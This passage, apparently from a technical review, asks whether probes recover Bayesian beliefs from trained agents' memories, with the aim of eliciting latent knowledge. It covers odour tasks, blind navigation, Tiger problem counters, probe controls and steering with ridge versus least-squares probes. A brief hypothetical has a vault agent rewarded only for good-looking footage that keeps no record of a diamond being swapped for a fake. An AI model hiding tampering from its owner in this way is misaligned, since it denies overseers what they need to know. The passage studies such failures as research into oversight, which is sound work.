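In the version of their odour task where a tenth of trials bring no reward, an odour means that a reward is on its way with probability 0.9. As time passes without one, the probability falls. After two seconds of waiting it is about 0.79, and after 2.8 seconds, the latest possible moment, it is zero. The exact posterior also divides this probability among the individual time steps. The correct prediction is a weighted sum of the posterior's entries:

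V = Σₛ V(s) b(s)

where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s. This formula holds because nothing the network does affects what happens next. At any moment, then, training checks one particular combination of the posterior's 25 probabilities. The network must also remember enough to keep that combination up to date, but the last event and the time since it occurred will do.

Hennig and colleagues trained twelve GRU networks at each of six sizes, from 2 units to 100. Two units were enough to predict reward, so the larger networks contained more belief information than their task required. Some of the extra information may be due to size alone, since larger untrained networks also contain more of it.

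A second measure needs no probe. Hennig and colleagues let each network settle into its resting activity between trials, gave it an odour, withheld the reward, and timed its return to rest. In the version where rewards sometimes fail, the posterior goes back to "between trials" as soon as the last possible reward time has passed, and the trained networks mostly did the same. In the version where a reward always comes, Bayes' rule gives no posterior for a reward that never arrives. The networks trained on this version varied more, and every one of them took longer to return to rest than any network from the other version. These timings are harder to attribute to the experimenter's probe, since nobody fitted anything to the posterior, but they check only one feature of the belief update, and a simple internal timer could reproduce them.

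They repeated the exercise in a task with a longer-lasting hidden fact. Trials came in blocks of five, and the reward was small throughout some blocks and ten times as large throughout others. No cue marked the block, so the network had to infer it from the rewards. Probes again recovered the posterior better from trained networks than from untrained ones. Between trials, an example network settled into one of two distinct patterns of activity, depending on the block. The patterns stayed distinct for as long as any interval in its training, but eventually merged during longer silences. The exact posterior would not change in this way, because silence gives no evidence about which block it is. A probe fitted on ordinary intervals could therefore give a confident answer about a fact the network was about to lose.

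*Echo of Bayes*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tests the hypothesis that agents with learned memories perform approximate Bayesian inference. In its two environments, probes of the trained recurrent networks reconstruct posteriors close to the correct ones. This agrees with the other results, though some of the inference may have happened in the probes rather than in the networks.

### Houses, cards and unknown ceilings

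Larger environments make more interesting tests, but experimenters then usually have to fall back on true-state labels. The most thorough example is *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). Its agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses that they had never visited. These "blind" agents sensed only their own position and heading. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for arriving, and neither the network nor the training had any component for making maps.

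The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera, although their routes were less direct. Without memory they almost always failed, and longer memory improved their performance up to about a thousand past steps.

Wijmans and colleagues first probed for collisions. The agent has no touch sensor, but it can infer that it has hit something if it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes. A linear probe identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and one that used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory reached 96%. True-state labels work well here because the agent can tell almost for certain from its own movements whether it hit something, so the exact posterior would rarely be far from 0 or 1.

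The map results are harder to interpret. The researchers trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw the floor plan from the agent's final memory state, limited to places within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. The overlap between the decoded and true maps, as a share of their combined area, averaged 32.5%. It was 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. The trained agent's memory clearly contains more information about the house, but nobody knows what score an ideal reasoner would get. A blind agent learns about walls mainly by bumping into them, so it must remain uncertain about much of the floor plan, and 32.5% could be close to the limit or well short of it.

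It is also unclear whether the knowledge in the decoded maps comes from the agent or the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, correctly predicting a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions depend on knowledge of how houses are laid out as well as on the agent's memory. The decoder was trained on many houses, so it could have supplied that knowledge itself and inferred the second wall from the agent's belief about the first.

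An experiment with a second agent gets around part of this problem. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to make the same journeys, starting with the first agent's final memory. Its routes were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest path, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. A fairer comparison is with second agents that had the same training but started with a blank memory, which it beat by 13 percentage points. The memory helped just as much on the return journey, so it can't be only a recording of the moves in order. This is good evidence that the memory holds spatial information in a form that a network of the same kind can learn to use, but it doesn't show that the first agent used the information in that form.

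In card games, what an agent should believe about its opponent's hand depends on how the opponent plays. *IRumAI* (2026) describes an agent for Indian rummy and a linear probe that predicts the opponent's hidden cards from the agent's activations. The baseline was simple card counting, which spreads probability evenly over all the cards the agent hasn't seen. When each method picked the 13 cards it rated most likely, the probe identified a share of the opponent's actual cards that was 9.9 percentage points higher. On a broader measure of ranking, its advantage was 3.4 points. The network had evidently learned something from the opponent's draws and discards, which card counting ignores. But card counting is a weak baseline. Because the test opponents were computer programs, an experimenter could in principle calculate the exact posterior by weighting each possible hand by the chance that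 the program holding it would have made the observed moves. Comparing the probe with that posterior would show how far its predictions are from the best possible ones.

One study of this kind probed for behaviour that an observer can already see. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) trained a recurrent agent on sparse rewards in randomly generated mazes and found a strong linear relationship between its internal activity and the paths it took. Disturbing the most informative parts of that activity sharply worsened its navigation. This ties the activity to behaviour, but a method for eliciting latent knowledge needs to recover facts that behaviour doesn't reveal.

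### Facts the reward never depended on

An agent can also observe a fact and not retain it. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by adding one or more variables to their environments. Each variable drifts randomly, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every step. The variables affect neither the maze nor the reward.

Tracking such a variable is easy. After the first few steps, the exact posterior is a bell curve of constant width, and each new reading moves its centre 62% of the way from the old estimate to the reading. An agent therefore needs to store only one number per variable, and the networks had 32 units in each of two layers. Even so, the GRU agents' information about the extra variables fell during training while their information about the maze rose. Both changes continued long after the agents had learned to act optimally. The Mountain Hike gave the same result for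 all five network types.

The loss of irrelevant information was only partial. With four extra variables in the T-Maze, the GRU's memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because four drifting variables contain much more information. One network type, the BRC, kept its irrelevant information in the T-Maze even with a single extra variable, and with four it also failed to learn the task. A tester therefore can't assume either that an agent has discarded irrelevant facts or that it has kept them.

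The blind navigators lost information about their own past in a similar way. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. The decoders did markedly worse on excursions, which are detours that loop back and are useless for reaching the goal. The researchers also tried to decode maps from agents with a depth camera, which receive strictly more information than the blind ones, and found no convincing evidence of any. They conjecture that sight offers easier solutions that make a map unnecessary.

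For ELK, this means that what an agent has observed is a poor guide to what can be elicited from it. The SmartVault's predictor needs information about tampering to predict the footage, but an agent trained only on reward may not need it. Suppose a vault agent's reward depends only on whether the footage looks good, and it once saw a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake. If the swap makes no difference to any later footage or to any action worth taking, training does not reinforce remembering it. The agent's memory may then contain no record of the swap for a probe to find, even though the owner would want to know about it.

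Here too, scoring against the exact posterior would penalize a method that accurately reads a forgetful agent. An experimenter can avoid this by asking about facts that the reward depends on, such as the side of the treasure in the T-Maze. The experimenter can also train the agent on several goals, or train it to predict its observations as well, so that remembering more of what it sees is useful. But this training changes the agent, so the results may not carry over to one that learned from a single reward.

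## When does a good probe show more than stored history?

Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem stores its last ten growls as a list, with +1 for each growl on the left and −1 for each on the right, and never combines them. Each growl multiplies the odds in favor of its side by 17/3, so the log odds that the tiger is on the left are 1.73 times the sum of the list. A probe that gives every item a weight of 1.73 and converts the total into a probability will match the exact posterior on every new episode of ten growls. The probe, not the agent, computed that probability from the growls stored in the agent's memory.

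Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for crediting the agent with an inference that the probe made. The complete history is always a sufficient statistic, so a strong enough probe can recover the posterior from any memory that preserves the history. This matters for ELK because a probe has to learn the inference from its labels. If it works from stored camera footage rather than from the agent's own conclusions, it may reproduce the judgments of a human labeler who was fooled by the footage.

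### Controls for the network and the probe

One control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to its own memory state, so it stores its inputs without having learned anything. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) calls this a reservoir effect.

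In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), control comparisons weakened what would otherwise have looked like strong evidence of learned beliefs. Abdullah X trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six visible symbols until their predictions were nearly optimal. Linear probes recovered the exact posterior over hidden states with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But linear probes did about as well on untrained transformers, and as well or better on a list of just the last four symbols.

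| How much each symbol reveals about the hidden state | KL divergence, trained network | KL divergence, untrained network | KL divergence, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| A moderate amount | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Little | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

X also sorted the activations into four clusters and counted how often each cluster followed each of the others. When symbols were moderately informative, training did bring these counts closer to the true transition probabilities (a divergence of 0.221, compared with 0.271 in untrained networks). In the other two settings, training made no clear difference.

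*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result for a network that assembles candidate drug molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

In the odour task, by contrast, trained networks scored well above untrained ones, probably because this task needs a longer memory. Before training, the networks of Hennig and colleagues responded only briefly to each observation, whereas the posterior can depend on an odour 14 time steps earlier. But even a clear gain over an untrained network doesn't answer the objection, because training may only have taught the network to store the odour for longer. Decodable beliefs also don't guarantee good performance. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* notes that beliefs are linearly decodable even from untrained networks, but in its own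 task, where the network had to decide when to act, near-optimal decisions required training the recurrent connections.

The other usual control is to limit the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these random labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

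| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity also distinguished trained from untrained networks much more clearly than accuracy did. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained substitute, but their selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. This suggests that the untrained network's probes relied more on recognising individual words.

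*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions in a sequence. In one of its controls, every activation at a given position gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. An experimenter could similarly assign a random label to each elapsed time in the odour task, where a probe that recovered only the time since the odour would predict much of the posterior.

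Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74% on random labels, although other evidence suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper doubts that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, which penalises probes that need a lot of capacity or data.

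The first of these objections is the serious one for beliefs, because applying Bayes' rule doesn't require memorisation. The probe of the ten stored growls uses a single repeated weight, so it could never fit random labels for the 1,024 possible lists. It would therefore look highly selective while doing all of the inference. A better safeguard is to train the same probe on the raw history and see how well it does. The plain Tiger problem fails this check, because a simple probe of the raw list already matches the posterior. If the tiger can move, the weight of an old growl depends on the growls around it, and a simple probe of the raw list no longer matches the posterior over long histories. Success on the memory state is then stronger evidence that the agent holds more than a stored history.

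### Does the memory drop what no longer matters?

Bayes' rule maps many histories to one posterior, so Kalburge and Lengyel test whether a network compresses its inputs as well as whether the posterior can be decoded from it. They train one probe to predict the posterior from the network's activations and another to reconstruct the network's inputs. If the network has replaced its inputs with the posterior, the first probe should succeed and the second should do badly. For comparison, they build a "copycat" network that just passes its inputs along.

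They applied this test to networks trained to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy signals. In two tasks without a time dimension, the posterior could be decoded, but in most cases the inputs could also be decoded about as well as from the copycat. In a third task, a recurrent network with 13 units tracked a drifting number through 40 noisy measurements. It discarded some information about old measurements, but much less than the optimal method would. Its estimates were accurate, yet the posterior was harder to decode from it than from the copycat, and became harder to decode as training went on. Shrinking the network to five units didn't help.

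These networks learned from squared error on a single estimate, which did little to encourage them to represent their uncertainty. An agent whose reward depends on uncertainty might do better. The standard is also demanding, because a network could have a belief and still store the evidence for it, just as a detective can reach a conclusion and still remember the clues. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker test of whether a linear probe can isolate the posterior from whatever else the network stores, but the trained networks didn't consistently pass that either.

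### Simulation in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues test for compression in another way, by asking whether a trained agent and a Bayes-optimal agent can stand in for each other. They borrow the method from the theory of state machines, which are systems that update an internal state with each input and produce an output from it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Feed the same observations and actions to both agents. At every step, record the trained agent's memory state and the Bayes-optimal agent's state, which is the exact posterior or an equivalent summary.
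2. Train one small neural network to map memory states to Bayes-optimal states, and another to map Bayes-optimal states to memory states.
3. On new episodes, measure the squared error of each map.
4. Let each agent act on the states that the map has produced for it, and compare the return with what the original states would have earned. In one direction, the Bayes-optimal policy acts on a posterior decoded from memory. In the other, the trained agent's output layers act on a memory state predicted from the posterior.

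Predicting the posterior from the agent's memory is ordinary probing, so the new information comes from the agent's return and from the reverse map, which predicts the memory from the posterior. The table shows how five simple memories would perform in the plain Tiger problem.

| What the agent remembers | Memory to posterior | Posterior to memory |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior | Succeeds | Succeeds |
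| Every growl, in order | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only which door to open, if any | Fails | Succeeds |
| Only the latest growl | Fails | Fails |
| The difference between left and right growls | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When the map from memory to posterior fails, either the memory has merged histories with different posteriors or the map is too weak. The reverse map usually fails because the memory distinguishes histories with the same posterior. For example, "left, right" and "right, left" both give a posterior of 0.5, but an agent that stores the growls in order has the memory state (1, −1) after the first history and (−1, 1) after the second. The reverse map must give the same output for both, and the best single output is (0, 0), which matches neither state.

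The agent's return helps show whether the extra detail matters. If the agent earns as much from the mapped memory states as before, it doesn't need the detail. If it earns less, its actions may depend on the order of the growls, or the averaged state (0, 0) may be one the agent has never encountered.

Making the maps more powerful has opposite effects in the two directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They even perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to a simple language algorithm. Their proof concerns interventions on activations, but a similar problem affects the map from memory to posterior, where a powerful enough map can do the inference itself. The reverse map can't succeed this way, because no function can turn one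 posterior into two different memory states. However, an agent whose memory never changes would easily pass the reverse test, so both maps have to succeed.

Mikulik and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks trained on a family of tasks, where the network had to adapt to a new task in each episode. In a typical prediction task, the network saw tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted the next one. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents across ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs.

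The Bayes-optimal agent could simulate the networks well, with low errors in both states and outputs. When the networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agent, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain details that no longer matter. For example, a Bayesian needs only the count of two heads and one tail after either heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads, but a network may end up in a different memory state after each sequence. In the bandit tasks, the state errors were often no lower after training than before, so those errors are weak evidence of learning. Before fitting the maps, Mikulik and colleagues reduced each memory state to as many dimensions as the Bayes-optimal state has, which could have removed some of the surplus detail they were looking for.

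### Near-optimal agents without a compact belief

Kuo and colleagues extended the method to six classes of task and compared two kinds of agent. Both have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, depending on the task. In the first kind, the whole network learns from reward. In the second, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network learns from reward which action to take.

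Even before training, the recurrent layers' states mapped onto the Bayes-optimal states with little error, as expected from the reservoir effect, so the low error was misleading. After training, these layers' reverse errors were still large in both kinds of agent. The bottleneck layers differed more between the two kinds, and the table gives their mean squared errors after training, multiplied by 100. Only figures for the same task and direction are comparable.

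| Task | Memory to Bayes, reward only | Memory to Bayes, with prediction | Bayes to memory, reward only | Bayes to memory, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers, fixed payoffs | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Two levers, changing payoffs (symmetric version) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger stays put, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger moves, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
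| Eleven levers, one informative | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the Tiger tasks, an experimenter who used only a probe would have picked the wrong agent as the more Bayesian one. With a stationary tiger, the posterior decoded from the reward-only agent was off by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the agent trained on prediction. The reverse errors were nearly three times as large for the reward-only agent. These errors vary a lot between training runs, and squared error grows with the size of a network's activations, so the exact ratio means little unless the activations are on a common scale. The ordering of the two agents is better evidence, because it is the same in all six classes of task.

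Even so, the reward-only agents came close to the best possible return in all but the eleven-lever task and the hardest Tiger task. Prediction, rather than reward, seems to bring the bottleneck closer to the posterior, since also training those layers on reward gave no consistent improvement.

Kuo and colleagues argue that the more compact representation also generalises better. They cite the moving-tiger test, in which the accuracy of the growls rose from 70% to 80% and the average return was −15.94 with prediction and −25.56 without. But reward-only agents had already fallen short on the 70% task, the hardest Tiger task, so some of the gap at 80% may carry over from there. Neither agent received the accuracy as an input, so the agent with prediction can't have done better by using that figure to adjust how much weight it gave each growl.

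### An agent that only counts growls

The last row of the table of five memories is a problem for simulation. In a constructed example, a Tiger agent stores only the number of left growls minus the number of right growls, much like the controller Kaelbling and colleagues derived. With one step left, it opens the door opposite the side with more growls if that side leads by two or more, and otherwise listens. This is optimal when listening is 85% accurate. Each lead corresponds to exactly one posterior, so maps from lead to posterior and from posterior to lead both succeed, and the agent earns the same reward as a Bayesian agent.

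Now announce that growls are only 70% reliable. Each growl then multiplies the odds by 7/3 instead of 17/3.

| Lead for one side | Probability at 85% accuracy | Best action | Probability at 70% accuracy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growl | 0.85 | Listen | 0.70 | Listen |
| Two growls | 0.97 | Open | 0.845 | Listen |
| Three growls | 0.99 | Open | 0.93 | Open |

An agent that tracks probability and has learned what the announcement means now waits for a lead of three before opening. The counter still opens at two, for an expected reward of −7, when listening would give −1. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to train both agents on a range of announced accuracies that excludes 70%, because an agent trained on only one accuracy can't be expected to have learned what the announcement means.

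Such training might produce a cleverer counter, which learns a different lead for each accuracy. Changing the accuracy within an episode would detect this counter too. Suppose a left growl arrives at 85% and then a right growl at 70%. The lead is zero, but the odds that the tiger is on the left are 17/3 × 3/7, a probability of 0.71. To get this right, an agent has to weight each growl as it arrives, and the running total of weighted growls is the log odds.

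There is a good case that the simple counter has a belief about the tiger in the original task. Its lead is two exactly when the posterior is 0.97 or 0.03, depending on the side, and it then acts as an agent with that belief should. Multiplying the number in its memory by 1.73 gives the log odds. The number itself isn't a probability, but it would be strange if having a belief depended on the choice of units.

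The argument against saying the counter has a belief is that it doesn't store how reliable growls are, so it would act the same way if the same lead meant a probability of 0.845. If a belief is something an agent can combine with new information and use for new purposes, the counter has only a rule for when to open doors.

The counter's behavior at 85% is consistent with both answers, so no test at 85% alone can decide between them. The second is safer to assume for ELK, because people most want to read beliefs in situations where they have no labels. A probe fitted to the counter at 85% would still give 0.97 at 70%. Someone who accepts the first answer can call 0.97 an accurate reading of a mistaken belief, but anyone who took it as a summary of the evidence would be misled.

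### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that a representation should meet to count as a belief, and they treat each as a matter of degree. They wrote the requirements for language models, but most of the tests for small agents correspond to one of them.

| Standard | What it requires | Tests in a small POMDP |
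|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the system should know the answer | Scores against the exact posterior, compared with untrained networks and raw histories |
| Coherence | Readings obey logic and probability, and rephrasing a claim does not change them | Checks that probabilities add up; the map from posterior to memory |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works across different subjects | A probe fitted in one setting and left unchanged in another |
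| Use | The system relies on the representation to produce its output | Return from mapped states; interventions on activations |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. In their earlier tests, probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple factual statements dropped to 40–60% accuracy when they added negated statements. Coherence alone is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

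They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence instead of accurate, but rejected this mainly because it is hard to say what a model should conclude from most of the internet. They concede that reasonableness might suit models trained on artificial data. A small POMDP can provide such data, and its exact posterior defines what is reasonable to believe after every history. They also leave open whether to require that beliefs change properly as evidence arrives. Small environments make that testable too, because researchers can compare the two agents at every step of a simulated episode.

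Coherence fits less closely. Herrmann and Levinstein apply it to sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The nearest equivalent for a Tiger agent is two histories with the same posterior. An agent can store these differently without contradicting itself, and it fails the coherence standard only if the difference changes the probe's output.

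At 85% accuracy, the growl counter does well on accuracy, coherence and use. It fails on uniformity, because at 70% its memory needs a different decoder. For trained networks, the evidence on use is the least precise. Simulation replaces the entire memory state, so a good return shows that the agent can act on what the posterior determines, but not that it relies on the direction a probe has found.

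## Does the network use what the probe reads?

To test whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can decode, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's reading changes, then look at the output. In most networks, they can tell whether the output changed but not whether it changed by the right amount. When the rules of the environment are known, they can compute the correct output for every possible belief. They can then shift the represented belief from 0.5 to 0.85, for example, and check whether the output matches the correct one for 0.85.

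### Three hidden states

Much of this work uses Mess3, a three-state hidden Markov model that produces a string of As, Bs and Cs. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol matching the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

If the three states start out equally likely, seeing an A raises the probability of the first to 0.85. If a B follows, the posterior probabilities of the three states become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Unlike opposite growls in the Tiger problem, the A and B don't cancel, because the state may have changed between them and the B is more recent. Each posterior is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Together, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever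 smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and fitted a linear probe for the exact posterior to its 64-dimensional final activations. Projected onto the plane identified by the probe, the activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail. This pattern developed gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but when they shuffled which posterior went with which history, the probe produced only a blob.

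Mess3 has the same weakness as the plain Tiger problem, because the posterior can be calculated from the correct output. The chance that the next symbol is an A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same formula holds for B and C with the other two states. A network that predicts well must therefore have the posterior in some form by the time it produces its output. Shai and colleagues also tried a process with 36 distinct posteriors, many of which imply the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the decoded beliefs tracked distances between the true posteriors (R² of 0.95) far better than they tracked distances between the predictions (0.31). The probe needed the activations of all layers, since no single layer held the whole posterior.

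Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks as in transformers. A hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to represent some of the processes they studied, but these processes have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. For these processes, the networks' activations matched beliefs over the compact description. The activations of networks with random weights matched the beliefs much less closely, unlike in X's experiments with hidden Markov models.

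None of this involved an intervention. Shai and colleagues note that they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updating.

### The better probe steers nothing

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran an intervention test on the same trained network. They listed all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, computed the exact posterior after each, and fitted two kinds of linear probe. One used ordinary least squares, which minimizes only the squared error. The other used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

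To steer the network with a probe, they made the smallest edit to the activations that would shift the probe's reading by the desired amount. They started from a belief near each corner of the triangle and steered towards 496 target beliefs spread evenly over it. Their measure of success is the intervention loss,

average of ‖output after the edit − correct output for the new belief‖²

which is small only if the output moves to the right place. They chose the ridge penalty that made this loss smallest.

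| Method | Error in decoding the posterior | Intervention loss | Variance of the activations along its directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 |
| Ridge regression (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 |

Distributed Alignment Search looks for directions by intervention instead of decoding. The ordinary probe decoded the posterior with about a fortieth of the ridge probe's error and reproduced the triangle almost perfectly, but steering along it had virtually no effect on the output, and its intervention loss was 110 times the ridge probe's. Steering with the ridge probe moved the network mostly to the right place, although the triangle it decoded was visibly distorted.

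The ordinary probe still looked about ten times better on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.00043 compared with the ridge probe's 0.0049, even though it could not be used to steer the network. An experimenter who chose between the two by held-out accuracy, as is standard, would have picked the wrong one for any purpose that involves changing the network's belief.

### Why the weights go to the wrong place

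The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Divide the activations into their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation. The fitting problem then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If zⱼ is the position of example j along one direction and fⱼ is the quantity to predict, both measured from their averages, the best weight w minimizes

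Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance of z and f ÷ (variance of z + λ/n)

Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, the divisor is close to zero, and even a small covariance produces a huge weight. The penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor at or above λ/n.

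Take an invented network with two directions. It uses the first to produce its output and never uses the second, which is nearly constant.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the belief | Weight with no penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| Nearly constant, unused | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 |

With the unpenalized probe, the smallest edit that raises the reading by 0.5 moves the activations by 0.05 along the unused direction and 0.0005 along the used one, so the output barely changes. With the penalty, the edit moves the activations by 5.1 along the used direction, and the output changes.

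The real network had an extreme case of this. The ordinary probe put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. A variance that small may be only rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues leave open why the direction covaries with the posterior. The covariance can't be sampling noise, because the data contained every possible sequence up to the maximum length. Discarding that direction might not have fixed the probe. The researchers searched the seven directions with the most weight, which together held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and found no combination that affected the output.

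The ordinary probe seems to get its readings mostly from information the network uses. A direction contributes to the variation in the reading in proportion to its squared weight times its variance. By that measure, the direction with 91.5% of the squared weight contributes less than a billionth of the variation. Most of the reading must come from directions with much larger variance, which the ridge probe also relies on. The low-variance directions add only a small final gain in accuracy. In the invented network, moving the activation by 5 along the direction the network uses changes the unpenalized reading by 0.5, which is the correct amount.

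The failed steering shows that the probe's weights are a bad guide to where the belief is, but the probe's readings might still follow a change in the network's belief. An experimenter could test this by shifting the belief along a direction already known to change it and checking whether the ordinary probe's reading shifts too. Emneby and colleagues did not report that test. It may matter more than the steering test for eliciting latent knowledge, since the aim is to read beliefs rather than control them.

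### Searching for the direction by intervention

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The method intervenes on activations instead of decoding them. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the source's activations into the base run, and check whether the output becomes what the algorithm would give if one of its variables had taken its value from the source input.

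The difficulty is knowing which part of the activations to copy. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the two neurons holds a mixture of both inputs. If the first neuron held only the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would turn the output to "true", but the output stays "false". If the experimenter first rotates the activations of both runs back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then undoes that rotation, the output is correct every time. The search uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until copying produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

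In Mess3, the "algorithm" is to compute the exact posterior and then make the correct prediction from it. Emneby and colleagues swapped two rotated coordinates and trained the rotation so that the swap produced the correct next-symbol probabilities for the source's posterior. Two coordinates are enough because the posterior's three probabilities add up to 1. They then reported the larger of the two angles between the resulting plane and each probe's plane in the 64-dimensional space. This angle was 89.8 degrees for the ordinary probe, which is almost perpendicular, and 28.9 degrees for the ridge probe, which is far closer than two random planes would be.

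The agreement is decent evidence that both methods have found roughly the directions the network uses, because they are trained differently. The ridge weights come from decoding alone, with interventions used only to choose among about a dozen penalties, yet the chosen weights landed near a plane found purely by intervention. But 28.9 degrees is a sizeable gap, and the algebra proves only that ordinary least squares is prone to a particular failure, not that ridge regression finds the right directions.

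A successful swap also does not show exactly what was swapped. In one of their tasks, Geiger and colleagues found a part of a language model that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". On closer inspection, it held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. Similarly, an agent in Tiger could store a list of the growls it has heard instead of a belief. Swapping the whole list would change its action just as swapping a belief would, so the tests for compression are still needed.

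Edits can also produce activations that the network would never produce by itself, and its response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. Copying activations from real runs reduces the risk. In the transformers that X trained on hidden Markov models, swapping in an activation from a different inferred state disturbed the output more than swapping in one from the same state. The difference in KL divergence was 0.227 when symbols gave a lot of information about the hidden state, but only 0.002 when they gave little.

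X also replaced activations with the average for one inferred state and compared the output with a target, the exact symbol probabilities for that state. With informative symbols, the divergence from the target fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The remaining 0.323 may come from the method rather than the network, because the target assumes certainty about the state, while the average represents the typical belief over many moments, which is less certain.

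### The same failure in a language model

Emneby and colleagues repeated their comparison on the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes to predict the person's birth year from its activations at the end of the name. Earlier work had shown that some direction in these activations controls the year the model gives, so if a probe failed to steer the model, the failure was due to the probe.

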